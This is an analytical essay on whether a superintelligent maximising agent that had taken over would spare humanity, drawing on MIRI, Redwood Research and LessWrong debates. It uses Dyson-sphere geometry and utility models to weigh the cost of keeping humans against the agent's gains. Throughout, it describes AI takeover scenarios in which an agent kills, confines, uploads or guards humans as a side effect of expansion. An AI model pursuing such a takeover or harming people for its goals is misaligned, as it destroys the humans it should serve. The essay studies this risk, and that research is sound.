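# Would a Maximising Agent Keep a Small Human Population Alive?

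## What is being asked, and how does the thin-slice argument run?

Writers on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence disagree about whether an agent far more powerful than humanity would keep some humans alive just because doing so would take few resources. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist, raises a version of the same question about an agent with purely moral aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, list "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" among the common questions in *Resources for Chapter 5*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

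An agent that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could catch nearly all of its light. Such a structure is called a Dyson sphere (or shell, or swarm), after the physicist Freeman Dyson. An agent seeking resources has good reason to build one, because the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth (*On Eating the Sun*, 2025). Less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on Earth. The agent could let that light through and people would go on living under an ordinary sky, or it could collect that light too and Earth would freeze.

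### How the agent chooses

The debate is mostly about a maximising agent, which always picks the option with the highest expected value by its own goal. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible results, each weighted by its probability. An agent that wants paperclips would choose an even chance of three thousand over a certain thousand, because the gamble has an expected value of 1,500 paperclips. The agent's goal, or utility function, is a rule that gives every outcome a number. For this agent, that number is how many paperclips ever exist, but a different agent's goal could count happy people or prime numbers written down.

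The argument relies heavily on two ideas from economics. The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. If Earth's sunlight could power a paperclip factory, an agent that leaves Earth its light forgoes the paperclips from that factory. Marginal value is the value added by one more unit of a resource, such as the paperclips that one more tonne of steel would make. Returns are linear if each further tonne adds as much value as the one before, and diminishing if it adds less. For example, a fifth winter coat adds less to a person's comfort than the first.

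The agent's resources are very large but finite. Because the universe is expanding, sufficiently distant galaxies are already beyond the reach of any spacecraft. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts the limit at about 16.6 billion light-years for something that leaves today at the speed of light, in coordinates that factor out the expansion. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. An agent's reachable resources, or cosmic endowment, are all the matter and energy it could ever get to. For an agent starting from Earth, they include billions of galaxies, though it can reach less if its ships are slower or leave later.

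### The argument in premises

What we call the thin-slice argument is that the agent would keep humans alive because they need only a small share of its resources. The argument has the following steps.

1. Keeping humans alive costs the agent a tiny fraction of its reachable resources.
2. The agent has some reason, however weak, to keep them alive.
3. That reason outweighs the cost.
4. So the agent keeps them alive.

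Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a full recent version of the argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He begins with industrial expansion, the rapid growth of the agent's factories, energy supply and spacecraft, first on Earth and then beyond. He expects this growth to kill everyone unless the agent has some motive to protect people. He estimates that protecting them would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and lose the agent well below a billionth of what it could eventually have. An extremely small motive could therefore be enough, depending on the agent's exact preferences.

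Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made much the same case two years earlier in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about 100 dollars a year, and Christiano observed that people would spend more than that on many odd causes, including respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

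Other writers give the agent different reasons to keep humans alive. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* tries to persuade even a paperclip maximiser that preserving human lives, with a very small part of its resources, serves its own interest. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) relies instead on some leftover sympathy, of the kind that would make most people unwilling to let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out. It says that the outcome "crucially depends" on the AI having this sympathy, and that the small amount of resources needed is not a sufficient reason.

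Each premise can fail separately. Premise 1, the tiny cost, depends on how large a share of resources humans would need. Premise 2, the weak reason, depends on whether an AI would have even slight concern for humans or, if not, whether trade, usefulness or outside parties could give it a reason to keep them alive. For an agent with moral aims, it also depends on what morality recommends. Premise 3, the comparison between the two, depends on whether slight concern would make a maximiser give up a slight share of its resources, and whether it would still do so once those resources had grown. Even if all three premises hold, humans could die for reasons unrelated to the cost of keeping them alive, such as a war over who takes control.

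Some notation helps to keep premise 1 apart from premise 3. Let $R$ be the agent's reachable resources and $c$ the part it must give up to keep humans alive. Let $V(x)$ be the value it gets from spending $x$ on everything else it wants, and $W$ the value it gets, directly or through some side benefit, from humans being alive. A maximising agent keeps them only if

$$W > V(R) - V(R - c).$$

The right-hand side is the opportunity cost. Premise 1 states that $c$ is small compared with $R$, but this does not imply that the opportunity cost is small compared with $W$, as premise 3 requires. If $R$ includes billions of galaxies, a billionth of it is still whole galaxies that the agent could use for whatever else it wants.

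Premise 2 also depends on an unstated assumption that the agent has no stronger reason to want humans gone. Christiano wrote that if the resources at stake are so slight, even a tiny preference for or against human survival settles the matter.

### Three agents that the debate runs together

People who argue about "the AI" in this debate often have different agents in mind. One is an indifferent agent, a maximiser whose goal gives no weight, for or against, to whether humans exist. Another is an agent with a weak preference, whose goal gives a small positive weight to humans among many other things. A third is the moral maximiser, whose goal is to bring about as much moral value as possible.

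The size of the universe does not show that an indifferent agent would keep humans alive. Unless humans are useful to it, $W$ is zero, and the inequality fails if the slice has any other use. A larger $R$ makes $c$ a smaller fraction of the total and, with diminishing returns, can also reduce the value of what the agent gives up, but the agent still takes a small loss and gets nothing in return.

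Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues for this conclusion by replying to a series of objections. Soares argues that living things contain energy, and that an agent that burns them can carry out its other plans slightly sooner, perhaps reaching a few more galaxies before they recede too far. One objection is that the agent could leave Earth alone and mine asteroids. Soares replies that it can take both the Sun and the biosphere, and that the only test for the biosphere is whether it yields more energy than the agent uses to collect it. The agent also doesn't need to touch anyone's body, since enclosing the Sun is enough to freeze the planet. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, Soares summarised the argument by saying that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

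Greenblatt and Christiano, who both defend the thin-slice argument, accept most of this. The Redwood Research notes state as bluntly as Soares does that everyone dies if an agent holds effectively all power and has no motive to keep humans, whether its own or supplied by others. Christiano thought pollution and heat from fast industrial growth were more likely to kill people than a Dyson sphere, but the result is the same. I can find no one in this exchange who thinks a truly indifferent agent would spare humans because the universe is big.

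Yudkowsky makes the same point by comparing the agent to a billionaire. In his September 2024 MIRI essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he replies to people who think the size of the solar system makes Earth safe. He estimates that an agent that left a gap for Earth's sunlight would give up 4.5 parts in ten billion of the solar energy it could collect. The same fraction of the 170-billion-dollar fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about 77 dollars, and Arnault will not send you 77 dollars just because he is rich.

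After readers took this as a claim about Arnault's character, Yudkowsky added that it was "a much narrower analogy than that". Arnault could spend 77 dollars on a biscuit if he wanted to, but his desire for it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth. The analogy is meant to counter only the inference that an AI that does not care about us will leave us alone because the solar system is large. Yudkowsky also argued that an agent that did care could keep everyone alive without needing a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need some 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

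Commenters on LessWrong raised several objections to the essay. Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so a prediction that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Humans would also be asking to keep something they already have, which is a more modest request than asking for a gift. And there is only one Earth to spare, whereas giving 77 dollars to every person alive would cost more than Arnault owns. One reply was that Arnault gives for his own purposes, and humans are not the obvious beneficiaries of an AI's giving. The objections somewhat weaken the title's flat prediction that superintelligences will not spare Earth. They don't refute the narrow point, because each depends on the billionaire having a motive to spare something, which an indifferent agent lacks.

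An indifferent agent might still leave Earth alone if further resources had no value to it. Yudkowsky thinks this is unlikely. He argues in the MIRI essay that if training produces a messy goal with a hundred parts, at least one part will probably always benefit slightly from "one more erg of energy" (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule). This is a guess about what training produces, and readers could reasonably doubt it. But an indifferent agent that needed no more resources would still have no reason to protect humans, and Greenblatt notes that its other activities might kill them.

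The thin-slice argument is therefore about an agent with a weak preference, and "weak" can mean two things. An agent with relative concern for something will spend a given fraction of its resources on it, however rich the agent is. An agent with absolute concern places a fixed value on it, and will spend resources on it only if they wouldn't produce more value elsewhere. A reader's comment on the Redwood Research notes gives a numerical example of absolute concern. The agent loses 1 point for each living human it kills, gains 10 points from a star that it hands over to humans, and gains 1,000 points from a star that it uses itself. It will never hand over a star, but it will give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. The commenter supposes that such an agent would accept a slower industrial expansion, and it would, provided the delay loses it fewer than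 eight million stars, which is far fewer than the Milky Way contains.

The moral maximiser is distinct from both. It may care a great deal about well-being without being specially attached to the beings who exist now, so it has to consider whether the resources that sustain humans could do more good in some other form. Some people welcome the prospect of better successors and regard a preference for humans as prejudice. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to them in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website. They describe themselves as technophiles who find this view appealing, but argue that a rush to superintelligence would ruin those hopes as well as kill the people alive today.

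Part of the disagreement under Soares's post comes from confusing these agents. Christiano replied that whether an AI would care a tiny amount was "really the crux of the issue". The researcher Carl Shulman agreed, and warned that telling the public they will almost certainly be killed, if that is false, would mislead people who care more about their families' lives than about distant galaxies. Soares answered that the post explained only why an *indifferent* AI would kill everyone, and that the claim that AI will not care needs a separate argument. He did think it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he did not regard the probable result as survival.

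### What would count as preserving humans

The cost of keeping humans depends on what the agent keeps. From the most expensive form to the cheapest, the main possibilities are:

- Earth left intact, with its oceans, climate and wildlife. Greenblatt still puts this below a billionth of the agent's resources.
- People in shelters, on Earth or elsewhere, while the agent wrecks the rest of the planet.
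- Running uploads. An upload is a digital copy of a person's mind running on a computer, and Greenblatt's guess for keeping everyone in this form is around a trillionth.
- Stored records, such as brain scans and genomes that no one is running or reviving.

Few people would count a stored record as survival. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons while its robots scan the victims' brains "for future study or revival". AI 2027 describes the scans and genomes as artefacts of an earlier era. Yudkowsky has mentioned the related possibility that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

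People are more evenly divided over whether someone survives being uploaded. The usual worry is that the original person dies and a copy carries on, and more professional philosophers hold that view than think the person survives. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. Soares counts the destruction of everyone's body as death in the ordinary sense, even if "exotic afterlives" follow. Greenblatt and Soares can therefore expect the same events but report different odds of survival.

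Even keeping people alive might not be enough. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI which liked humans would probably want to edit them first, just as people who love nature might still remove its agonising parasites. *AI 2027* also describes altered humans, bioengineered beings that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. Greenblatt agrees that changing someone into a very different person without informed consent amounts to killing them. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that confining unedited, happy humans to a "terrarium" would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because humanity could have had the stars. This last objection is about how much humans would lose, since the people in the terrarium would still be alive.

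Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct only if everyone dies within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. By that standard, humanity would avoid extinction if a few thousand people survived in a shelter, even if the other eight billion died.

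## How large a share of resources would humans need?

The share of sunlight humans would need is the easiest to calculate, because it takes only geometry. Suppose the agent has already surrounded the Sun with collectors and has stopped growing. It then loses whatever share of its power the humans take up.

### Sunlight, food and uploads

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled a distance $d$, it has spread over a sphere with an area of $4\pi d^2$. Earth, with radius $R$, catches as much of it as a flat disc with an area of $\pi R^2$ would. Earth's radius is 6.37 million metres and its distance from the Sun is 149.6 billion metres, so its share is

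$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}=\frac{R^2}{4d^2}=\frac{(6.37\times10^{6})^2}{4\times(1.496\times10^{11})^2}\approx4.5\times10^{-10}.$$

Yudkowsky gives this figure, 4.5 parts in ten billion, in his MIRI essay. He got it from OpenAI's o1 model and checked only that it had about the right number of zeros, but it is correct.

The Sun puts out about $3.8\times10^{26}$ watts, of which Earth receives about $1.7\times10^{17}$. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, less than a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

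Most of that sunlight warms the oceans, drives the weather or falls on empty desert. An agent that only wants to keep people's bodies going can manage with far less. At Yudkowsky's figure of 100 watts per body, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, and their share of the Sun's output is

$$\frac{8\times10^{9}\times100}{3.8\times10^{26}}\approx2\times10^{-15}.$$

The energy that all human bodies burn is about 2 parts in $10^{15}$ of the Sun's output, or roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight Earth receives. Keeping people alive would take more than this, because crops turn very little of the light that falls on them into food, and people also need warmth and clean air. If the agent gave humanity the 12 trillion watts that people use now, the share would rise to about 3 parts in $10^{14}$, which is still thousands of times less than the share that reaches Earth. A small population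 would need far less, since the bodies of ten thousand people burn one megawatt in total, about 3 parts in $10^{21}$ of the Sun's output.

Uploads might need even fewer resources. *Cosmic endowment*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, roughly estimates that one human-equivalent mind would need $10^{16}$ operations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per synapse per second. It also estimates that a star surrounded by solar panels could power about $10^{42}$ operations per second. On these figures, eight billion uploads would use about 8 parts in $10^{17}$ of the Sun's output, or about 4 watts each. The article expresses doubt that 100 operations per second could faithfully simulate a synapse, so uploads could need a good deal more power.

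An agent that leaves Earth intact also gives up the planet's matter, which is worth more to it than the sunlight. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, but receives a several thousand times smaller share of its light. Ord points out that matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, far more than stars get from fusion. An agent that could do this with Earth would get about a million times as much energy as the planet will receive from the Sun over the next five billion years. The engineering may never work, but the comparison helps to explain why Greenblatt expects keeping people in shelters to take fewer resources than keeping Earth intact. With people in shelters, the agent can use the rest of the planet.

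Similarly, an agent that wanted to take the Sun apart for its mass would have to either give up all of that mass for Earth's sake or light and warm Earth some other way.

### A gap that has to follow Earth

The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion assumes a hole that always stays lined up with Earth. But collectors closer to the Sun than Earth would orbit faster than Earth does, taking only 88 days at Mercury's distance, so a hole in the swarm would soon drift out of line. The simplest remedy is to leave out every collector that would ever pass between the Sun and Earth, which opens a narrow strip all the way round the sphere.

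Seen from the Sun, Earth is $2R/d$ radians across, and the strip must be that wide. On a sphere of radius 1, which has an area of $4\pi$, the strip is $2\pi$ long. Its share of the sphere is therefore

$$\frac{2\pi\times2R/d}{4\pi}=\frac{R}{d}\approx4\times10^{-5}.$$

This is 4 parts in 100,000, or nearly 100,000 times the area of a hole that moves with Earth. In Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault, the 77 dollars becomes about 7 million dollars.

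The agent can avoid most of this loss if its collectors can move aside. Each one might turn edge-on as it crosses the line between the Sun and Earth, then turn back. Alternatively, the agent could collect all the light and send a little of it to Earth with mirrors or lamps. Either system would need constant upkeep. Collectors fail and drift, so an agent that stopped maintaining the gap would gradually cut off Earth's light, even if it had meant to spare Earth.

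Both calculations also treat the Sun as a point, but it is over a hundred times as wide as Earth, and we receive light from all of its visible face. For people on Earth to see the whole disc, a hole in a shell at Mercury's distance would have to cover about 1 part in 70,000 of the shell, and a permanent strip would have to cover nearly 1 per cent. Most of the light leaving through these larger openings would miss Earth, though, and the agent could catch it with more collectors further out. Keeping Earth's natural sunlight would therefore use at least 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and a crude design could use millions of times more.

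### How much the agent could reach

The Sun's output would let an agent expand far beyond the Solar System. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, design small probes that copy themselves using whatever material they find on arrival. They assume that the self-copying part weighs 30 grams and that most of a probe's launch weight is fuel for slowing down. The probes travel at 50 per cent of the speed of light if they use fission rockets to slow down, 80 per cent with fusion and 99 per cent with antimatter. About six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to start colonising every galaxy within reach. Earth would take about 1.5 million years to receive that much energy as sunlight.

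Ord multiplies an estimate of the density of galaxies by the volume of the affectable universe and gets about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. These galaxies contain between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars. By his figures, Earth intercepts about $2\times10^{17}$ watts of sunlight, while the Sun emits $4\times10^{26}$, the Milky Way $4\times10^{37}$ and the affectable universe $4\times10^{46}$. Earth's sunlight is thus about 5 parts in $10^{30}$ of all the starlight within reach.

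Astronomers broadly agree on where the limit lies. They measure it by redshift, which is how much the expansion of space has stretched a galaxy's light. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts it at a redshift of about 1.8, as Ord does, and *A Map of the Universe* puts it at 1.69. Estimates of the number of stars inside the limit vary more. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about $2\times10^{21}$ stars, while Arbital estimates that probes could reach $4\times10^{20}$.

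The philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates are lower still, ranging from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ stars according to Pablo (2022), a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. *Nick Bostrom: How Big Is the Cosmic Endowment?*, a LessWrong post that quotes his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, shows that he considered probes travelling at 50 and 99 per cent of the speed of light. Speed matters because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance. According to Ord, ships that keep up half the speed of light reach half as far as light does, and so can reach an eighth of the galaxies. At a tenth of the speed of light, they can reach only a thousandth.

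The cube rule predicts only an eightfold difference between Bostrom's two speeds, much less than his range spans. Different assumptions about the journey may explain part of the rest. Ord notes that the expansion of space slows a coasting ship, so it must speed up again along the way to keep its pace.

Nobody knows how much of this matter an agent could use. Ord says that dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98 per cent of all matter and may be impossible to use. But stars release less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as starlight, so an agent with a better way of turning mass into energy could get much more out of each star than solar collectors would.

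Ord's limit also assumes that dark energy, which is speeding up the universe's expansion, keeps a constant density. Maps of galaxies from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) have cast some doubt on this. UC Santa Cruz (2025) reported that the evidence for changing dark energy ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which other data researchers combined with DESI's. Physicists want 5 sigma, or a 1 in 3.5 million chance of a fluke, before claiming a discovery.

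Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, found that leaving out 194 nearby supernovae from an analysis of DESI's first-year data removed most of the support for dark energy that changes over time. The three-year data favour a change even without supernovae. In one model that Gialamas fitted, the universe has a 93.8 per cent probability of eventually stopping its expansion and collapsing. That probability depends on the model's starting assumptions, though, and in the best single fit the universe does not collapse.

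If dark energy weakened enough, the limit on travel could disappear. Ord suspects the agent's resources would still be finite, because most matter may decay before anyone reaches it and other civilisations would eventually claim their own regions. Premise 1 doesn't depend on how far the agent could travel. More galaxies would make Earth's share even smaller, and an agent that could never leave the Solar System would still give up only 4.5 parts in ten billion of its sunlight, provided it managed the gap well.

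### What the published estimates include

Yudkowsky's 4.5 parts in ten billion is a share of the Sun's output, whereas Greenblatt's "less than one billionth" and Christiano's figure are shares of everything the agent could eventually have. A billionth of that is vastly more than Earth's sunlight. Their figures amount to so much more mainly because they include the delay to the agent's expansion.

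| What the agent keeps | Estimate | Share of what | What the estimate includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight (MIRI) | 4.5 in ten billion | The Sun's output | Light that reaches Earth through a perfectly managed gap; leaves out Earth's matter |
| Eight billion bodies (from MIRI's 100 watts each) | 2 in a million billion | The Sun's output | Energy that bodies burn; leaves out losses in making food, and shelter |
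| Humans alive (Christiano) | 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion | All the agent's resources | Everything the agent would gain by killing humans, mostly through faster growth |
| An intact Earth (Redwood Research) | Probably less than 1 in a billion | Long-run reachable resources | Avoiding catastrophic damage to the environment, including any delay |
| Living bodies (Redwood Research) | Probably well below 1 in a billion; less than an intact Earth | Long-run reachable resources | A delay of probably less than a month; allows the agent to ruin the rest of Earth |
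| Uploads only (Redwood Research) | About 1 in a trillion, perhaps less | Long-run reachable resources | Running digital minds, with no living bodies |

All of these figures are calculated or guessed rather than measured. The sunlight figure follows exactly from geometry, but it assumes a structure that nobody has built. Christiano calls his range a guess, and its upper end is a thousand times its lower end. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and their subject as very speculative, and he says the resources needed for uploads depend on the details of the agent's industrial expansion.

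Greenblatt's ranking is more reliable than his numbers. The energy calculations give the same order. Keeping the Earth intact would take far more resources than keeping people alive in their bodies, which would probably take more than running them as uploads.

### The cost of guarding against a rival

Humans might also pose a security risk to the agent. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, and Soares argues that the second could in principle cause trouble for the first. He thinks the agent would find it easier to take humans apart than to secure all its infrastructure against whatever they built next, or to run surveillance that could catch people actively trying to evade it.

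Shulman replied that the agent could assign several superintelligent guards to every human. The guards could also run the humans' habitat and maintain their technology. They would be more copies of the AIs and robots that the agent already used elsewhere. Shulman argued that they would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep the humans alive, and far less than a trillionth of the agent's resources.

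Arbital's numbers make this plausible. Ten guards that each did as much computing as one human brain would use about 40 watts per person, less than half of what the person's body uses. If each guard needed a thousand times as much computing, the ten would use about 38 kilowatts, far more than the person's body. Guarding all eight billion people this way would still take only 8 parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output, several hundred times less than the sunlight that reaches Earth. Shulman's larger point therefore holds even if the guards are too inefficient for his comparison with bodies to be right.

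People who side with Soares tend to worry less about energy than about the agent's safeguards against humans failing. One LessWrong commenter could think only of complicated safeguards, such as a world government that stopped people building computers or a separate AI to watch over Earth. The commenter wrote that killing everyone would surely take less than a day. Someone replied that the agent wouldn't need to ban computers, because it could easily defeat any AI humans trained on their limited hardware.

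The commenter was not convinced that a superintelligence could treat another with a trillionth of its computing power as barely a nuisance, the way an army of a billion soldiers could treat a hundred soldiers. The commenter thought the argument for killing humans needed only one premise, that the agent would lose notably more from the threat than from killing them. That would be enough for an indifferent agent, but an agent with a weak preference for keeping humans would also count what it gained from having them alive, so it might spare them even then.

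Guarding people for a very long time might be harder. The same commenter imagined humans living under guard for $10^{36}$ years, during which someone as gifted as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan might work out in their head how to build an AI and then find a hidden way to run it. But the agent would start far ahead and have just as long to improve its guards.

The disagreement is about how likely humans are to one day take everything from the agent. If that probability is $p$, the agent's expected loss is a fraction $p$ of its resources, on top of the humans' upkeep. At one in a million, this loss would be a thousand times Greenblatt's upper figure for an intact Earth. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious inconvenience from humans well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. This seems reasonable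 for an agent that has already won, rather than one still fighting for power, but nobody can test a probability that small.

The danger also depends on how the agent keeps people. Eight billion people on an open planet have mines, laboratories and places to hide, while uploads run on hardware that the agent controls and can pause. An agent that feared a rival could therefore reduce the risk by keeping humans only as uploads, or by keeping just a few thousand in a shelter.

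## Does slight concern for humans make a maximiser give them a slight share?

Suppose Greenblatt is right that the agent would lose less than a billionth of its reachable resources by leaving Earth intact. An agent that slightly prefers a world with humans in it still has to weigh that preference against whatever else it could do with that billionth. A simple allocation model shows how the result depends on the agent's goals.

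### The preservation condition

Give the agent a fixed total $R$ of resources, counted in galaxies, and leave aside for now what happens as $R$ grows. Keeping humans alive takes $c$ of them. As before, $W$ is what human survival is worth to the agent, $V(x)$ is what it gets from spending $x$ on everything else, and it keeps humans only if

$$W > V(R)-V(R-c)\approx V'(R)\,c.$$

The approximation holds when $c$ is a tiny part of $R$. $V'(R)$ is the marginal value of a galaxy to an agent that already has $R$ of them.

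With linear returns, every galaxy is worth the same amount $v$, and the condition becomes $W > vc$. This doesn't depend on the total $R$, so it makes no difference to the agent that $c$ is a small fraction of what it has. Suppose an agent with a billion galaxies values each one at 1,000 and human survival at 10, and keeping humans alive takes one galaxy. It would lose 1,000 to gain 10, so it refuses. Its preference for human survival is still real, because it would keep humans alive if that took less than a hundredth of a galaxy, which is a billion stars if a galaxy has a hundred billion.

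So whether a linear agent would refuse in practice depends on whether sparing humans would really lose it a galaxy. Giving them a star of their own would take much less. In the comments under the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt puts a whole star at far less than one part in $10^{20}$ of the agent's resources. He says the main loss for a patient agent with linear returns comes from the delay while it moves people into shelters or avoids boiling the oceans. He thinks sparing the planet would probably delay the agent by less than a year, and puts the loss at around a billionth of its resources. Another commenter replied that this is still a lot of galaxies. On Ord's estimate that 20 billion are within reach, it is about 20, and the linear agent in the example would give them up only if it valued human survival at more than 20,000.

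The agent's patience also matters. If it values anything that comes a month later 1 per cent less, a month's delay loses it 1 per cent of everything, which is ten million times a billionth. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons slight concern might not be enough, but adds that an impatient agent would also care less about taking over.

### Why linear goals give all-or-nothing answers

Now let the agent divide its galaxies however it likes. Each galaxy it gives to humans is worth $a$ to it, and each one it spends on anything else is worth $v$. If it gives humans $h$ galaxies, its total is

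$$ah+v(R-h)=vR+(a-v)h.$$

Plotted against $h$, this is a straight line, so unless it is flat, it is highest at one end. The agent gives humans nothing if $a$ is less than $v$ and everything if $a$ is greater than $v$. Economists call an answer at the end of the range a corner solution. In the example, raising $a$ from 999 to 1,001 would take humans from no galaxies to all billion. No value of $a$ makes a small share the agent's single best choice.

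*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a result of this kind in a formal model. In one scenario, an AI that gives no weight to human consumption takes over and diverts all energy and materials to making paperclips. The probability of human survival immediately falls to zero. With linear returns, the result would be the same if $a$ were small and positive instead of zero.

### Diminishing returns and goals with a ceiling

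A logarithmic agent values its resources at $1{,}000\ln x$, so that each doubling of its galaxies adds the same amount of value. Giving up $c$ galaxies costs it

$$-1{,}000\,\ln\!\left(1-\frac{c}{R}\right)\approx 1{,}000\,\frac{c}{R}.$$

The agent's loss depends only on the fraction $c/R$ of its resources that it gives up. If it gives up one galaxy in a billion, it loses a millionth of a unit of value, so if human survival is worth 10 units to it, it readily makes the trade. It would give up nearly 1 per cent of its resources, or about ten million galaxies, before refusing.

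The table compares four agents that each have a billion galaxies and could keep humans alive by giving up one. The bounded agent can never get more than a million units of value, however many galaxies it has.

| Value of $x$ galaxies | Value lost with one galaxy | Keeps humans worth 10? | Smallest $W$ that suffices, as a share of the value of all the galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: $1{,}000x$ | 1,000 | No | 1 in a billion |
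| Square root: $1{,}000\sqrt{x}$ | 0.016 | Yes | 1 in 2 billion |
| Logarithmic: $1{,}000\ln x$ | 0.000001 | Yes | 1 in 21 billion |
| Bounded: $1{,}000{,}000\,x/(x+1{,}000{,}000)$ | 0.000001 | Yes | 1 in a trillion |

The linear and logarithmic agents differ less than they appear to. A billion galaxies are worth a trillion to the linear agent but only about 20,700 to the logarithmic one, so a value of 10 is a far larger share of the logarithmic agent's total. If human survival were worth a hundred-billionth of the total to each agent, both would refuse.

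Even a linear agent will give up a billionth of its resources for something it values more than a billionth of everything it could otherwise have. Agents with diminishing returns will do it for less. Slight concern for humans is therefore enough to get them a slight share if the agent values their survival at a small fraction of everything it could otherwise have, but it may get them nothing if the agent values their survival at only a small fraction of a single galaxy.

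Returns can also diminish too slowly to help. An agent that valued its galaxies at $1{,}000x^{0.99}$ would have diminishing returns by the usual definition, but the billionth galaxy would still be worth about 805 to it. The exponent would have to fall below about 0.79 before the agent gave up that galaxy to keep humans it valued at 10. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, reserves "diminishing returns" for returns that grow more slowly than any root of $x$, which typically means logarithmically or slower. Vallstrom suggests that a society with such returns might have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies. The paper's evidence includes findings that people's life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their income, but an AI's goal need not have the same shape.

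A ceiling on the total value an agent can get makes it even more generous, provided it gets near that ceiling. The bounded agent in the table gets half its maximum possible value from its first million galaxies, so the billionth adds almost nothing. If it needed $10^{15}$ galaxies to get halfway, its returns would be practically linear over everything it could reach.

An agent that wants a million paperclips and no more might still want extra galaxies, to be more certain of getting them. But the value of each extra backup falls quickly. If each of $n$ independent factories has an even chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is $1/2^n$, which is below one in $10^{30}$ with a hundred factories. Almost any positive $W$ would outweigh the remaining risk.

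Trained goals may well be mixtures, like Yudkowsky's messy goal with a hundred parts, at least one of which always benefits from more energy. Suppose more energy no longer helps ninety-nine of the parts, and each further galaxy adds 0.001 to the value of the last. The agent will still want every star, but keeping humans now reduces only what it gains from that last part. If it valued humans at 10, it would give up as many as ten thousand galaxies to keep them. Yudkowsky's point is enough to show that an indifferent agent would take Earth's sunlight, but not that an agent with a weak preference for keeping humans would.

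### Goals that produce fixed shares

So far the model has added $W$ to $V$, so humans are worth the same to the agent whatever else it has. A goal can also multiply. Let $H$ be the resources that go to humans and $X$ the resources that go to everything else, and suppose the agent maximises

$$H^{\alpha}X^{1-\alpha},\qquad H+X=R,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. Its logarithm is $\alpha\ln H+(1-\alpha)\ln(R-H)$, which is highest where

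$$\frac{\alpha}{H}=\frac{1-\alpha}{R-H},\qquad\text{so}\qquad H=\alpha R.$$

Humans get the fraction $\alpha$ of the total, however large that is. If $\alpha$ is a billionth, they get one galaxy out of a billion, or 20 out of 20 billion.

This is the relative concern that the thin-slice argument needs, but it is slight only in how much the agent gives humans. The product is zero if humans get nothing, so the agent would sacrifice nearly all its other projects to keep their share above zero.

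### Peaches and apples

Greenblatt put the chance that an AI's small motivations would fail to save people at around 20 per cent. A commenter on his post thought he had this backwards, arguing that small motivations fail by default and that an AI would need "extra machinery" for them to matter.

The commenter argued that caring slightly about humans doesn't imply giving them a slight percentage of resources. If preserving Earth means giving up a galaxy, that galaxy is just as useful to the AI whether it is one of a billion or the only one. Greenblatt must therefore be assuming that the AI has steeply diminishing returns on all its other desires, or some drive for variety. Someone who values peaches at 5 dollars and apples at 5 cents, and has no taste for variety, eats only peaches rather than buying apples 1 per cent of the time. Even someone with a modest taste for variety might be content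 with their five favourite fruits and never eat apples, their tenth favourite.

The fruit buyer is at a corner solution, but the analogy leaves out price, which is what the thin-slice argument is about. If peaches sell for a dollar each, a cent's worth of peach is worth 5 cents to the buyer, so the buyer will also take an apple if it sells for less than a cent. A low enough price can make up for a weak preference even when returns are linear. The commenter's example can still be right about humans, because it assumes that providing for them would take a galaxy.

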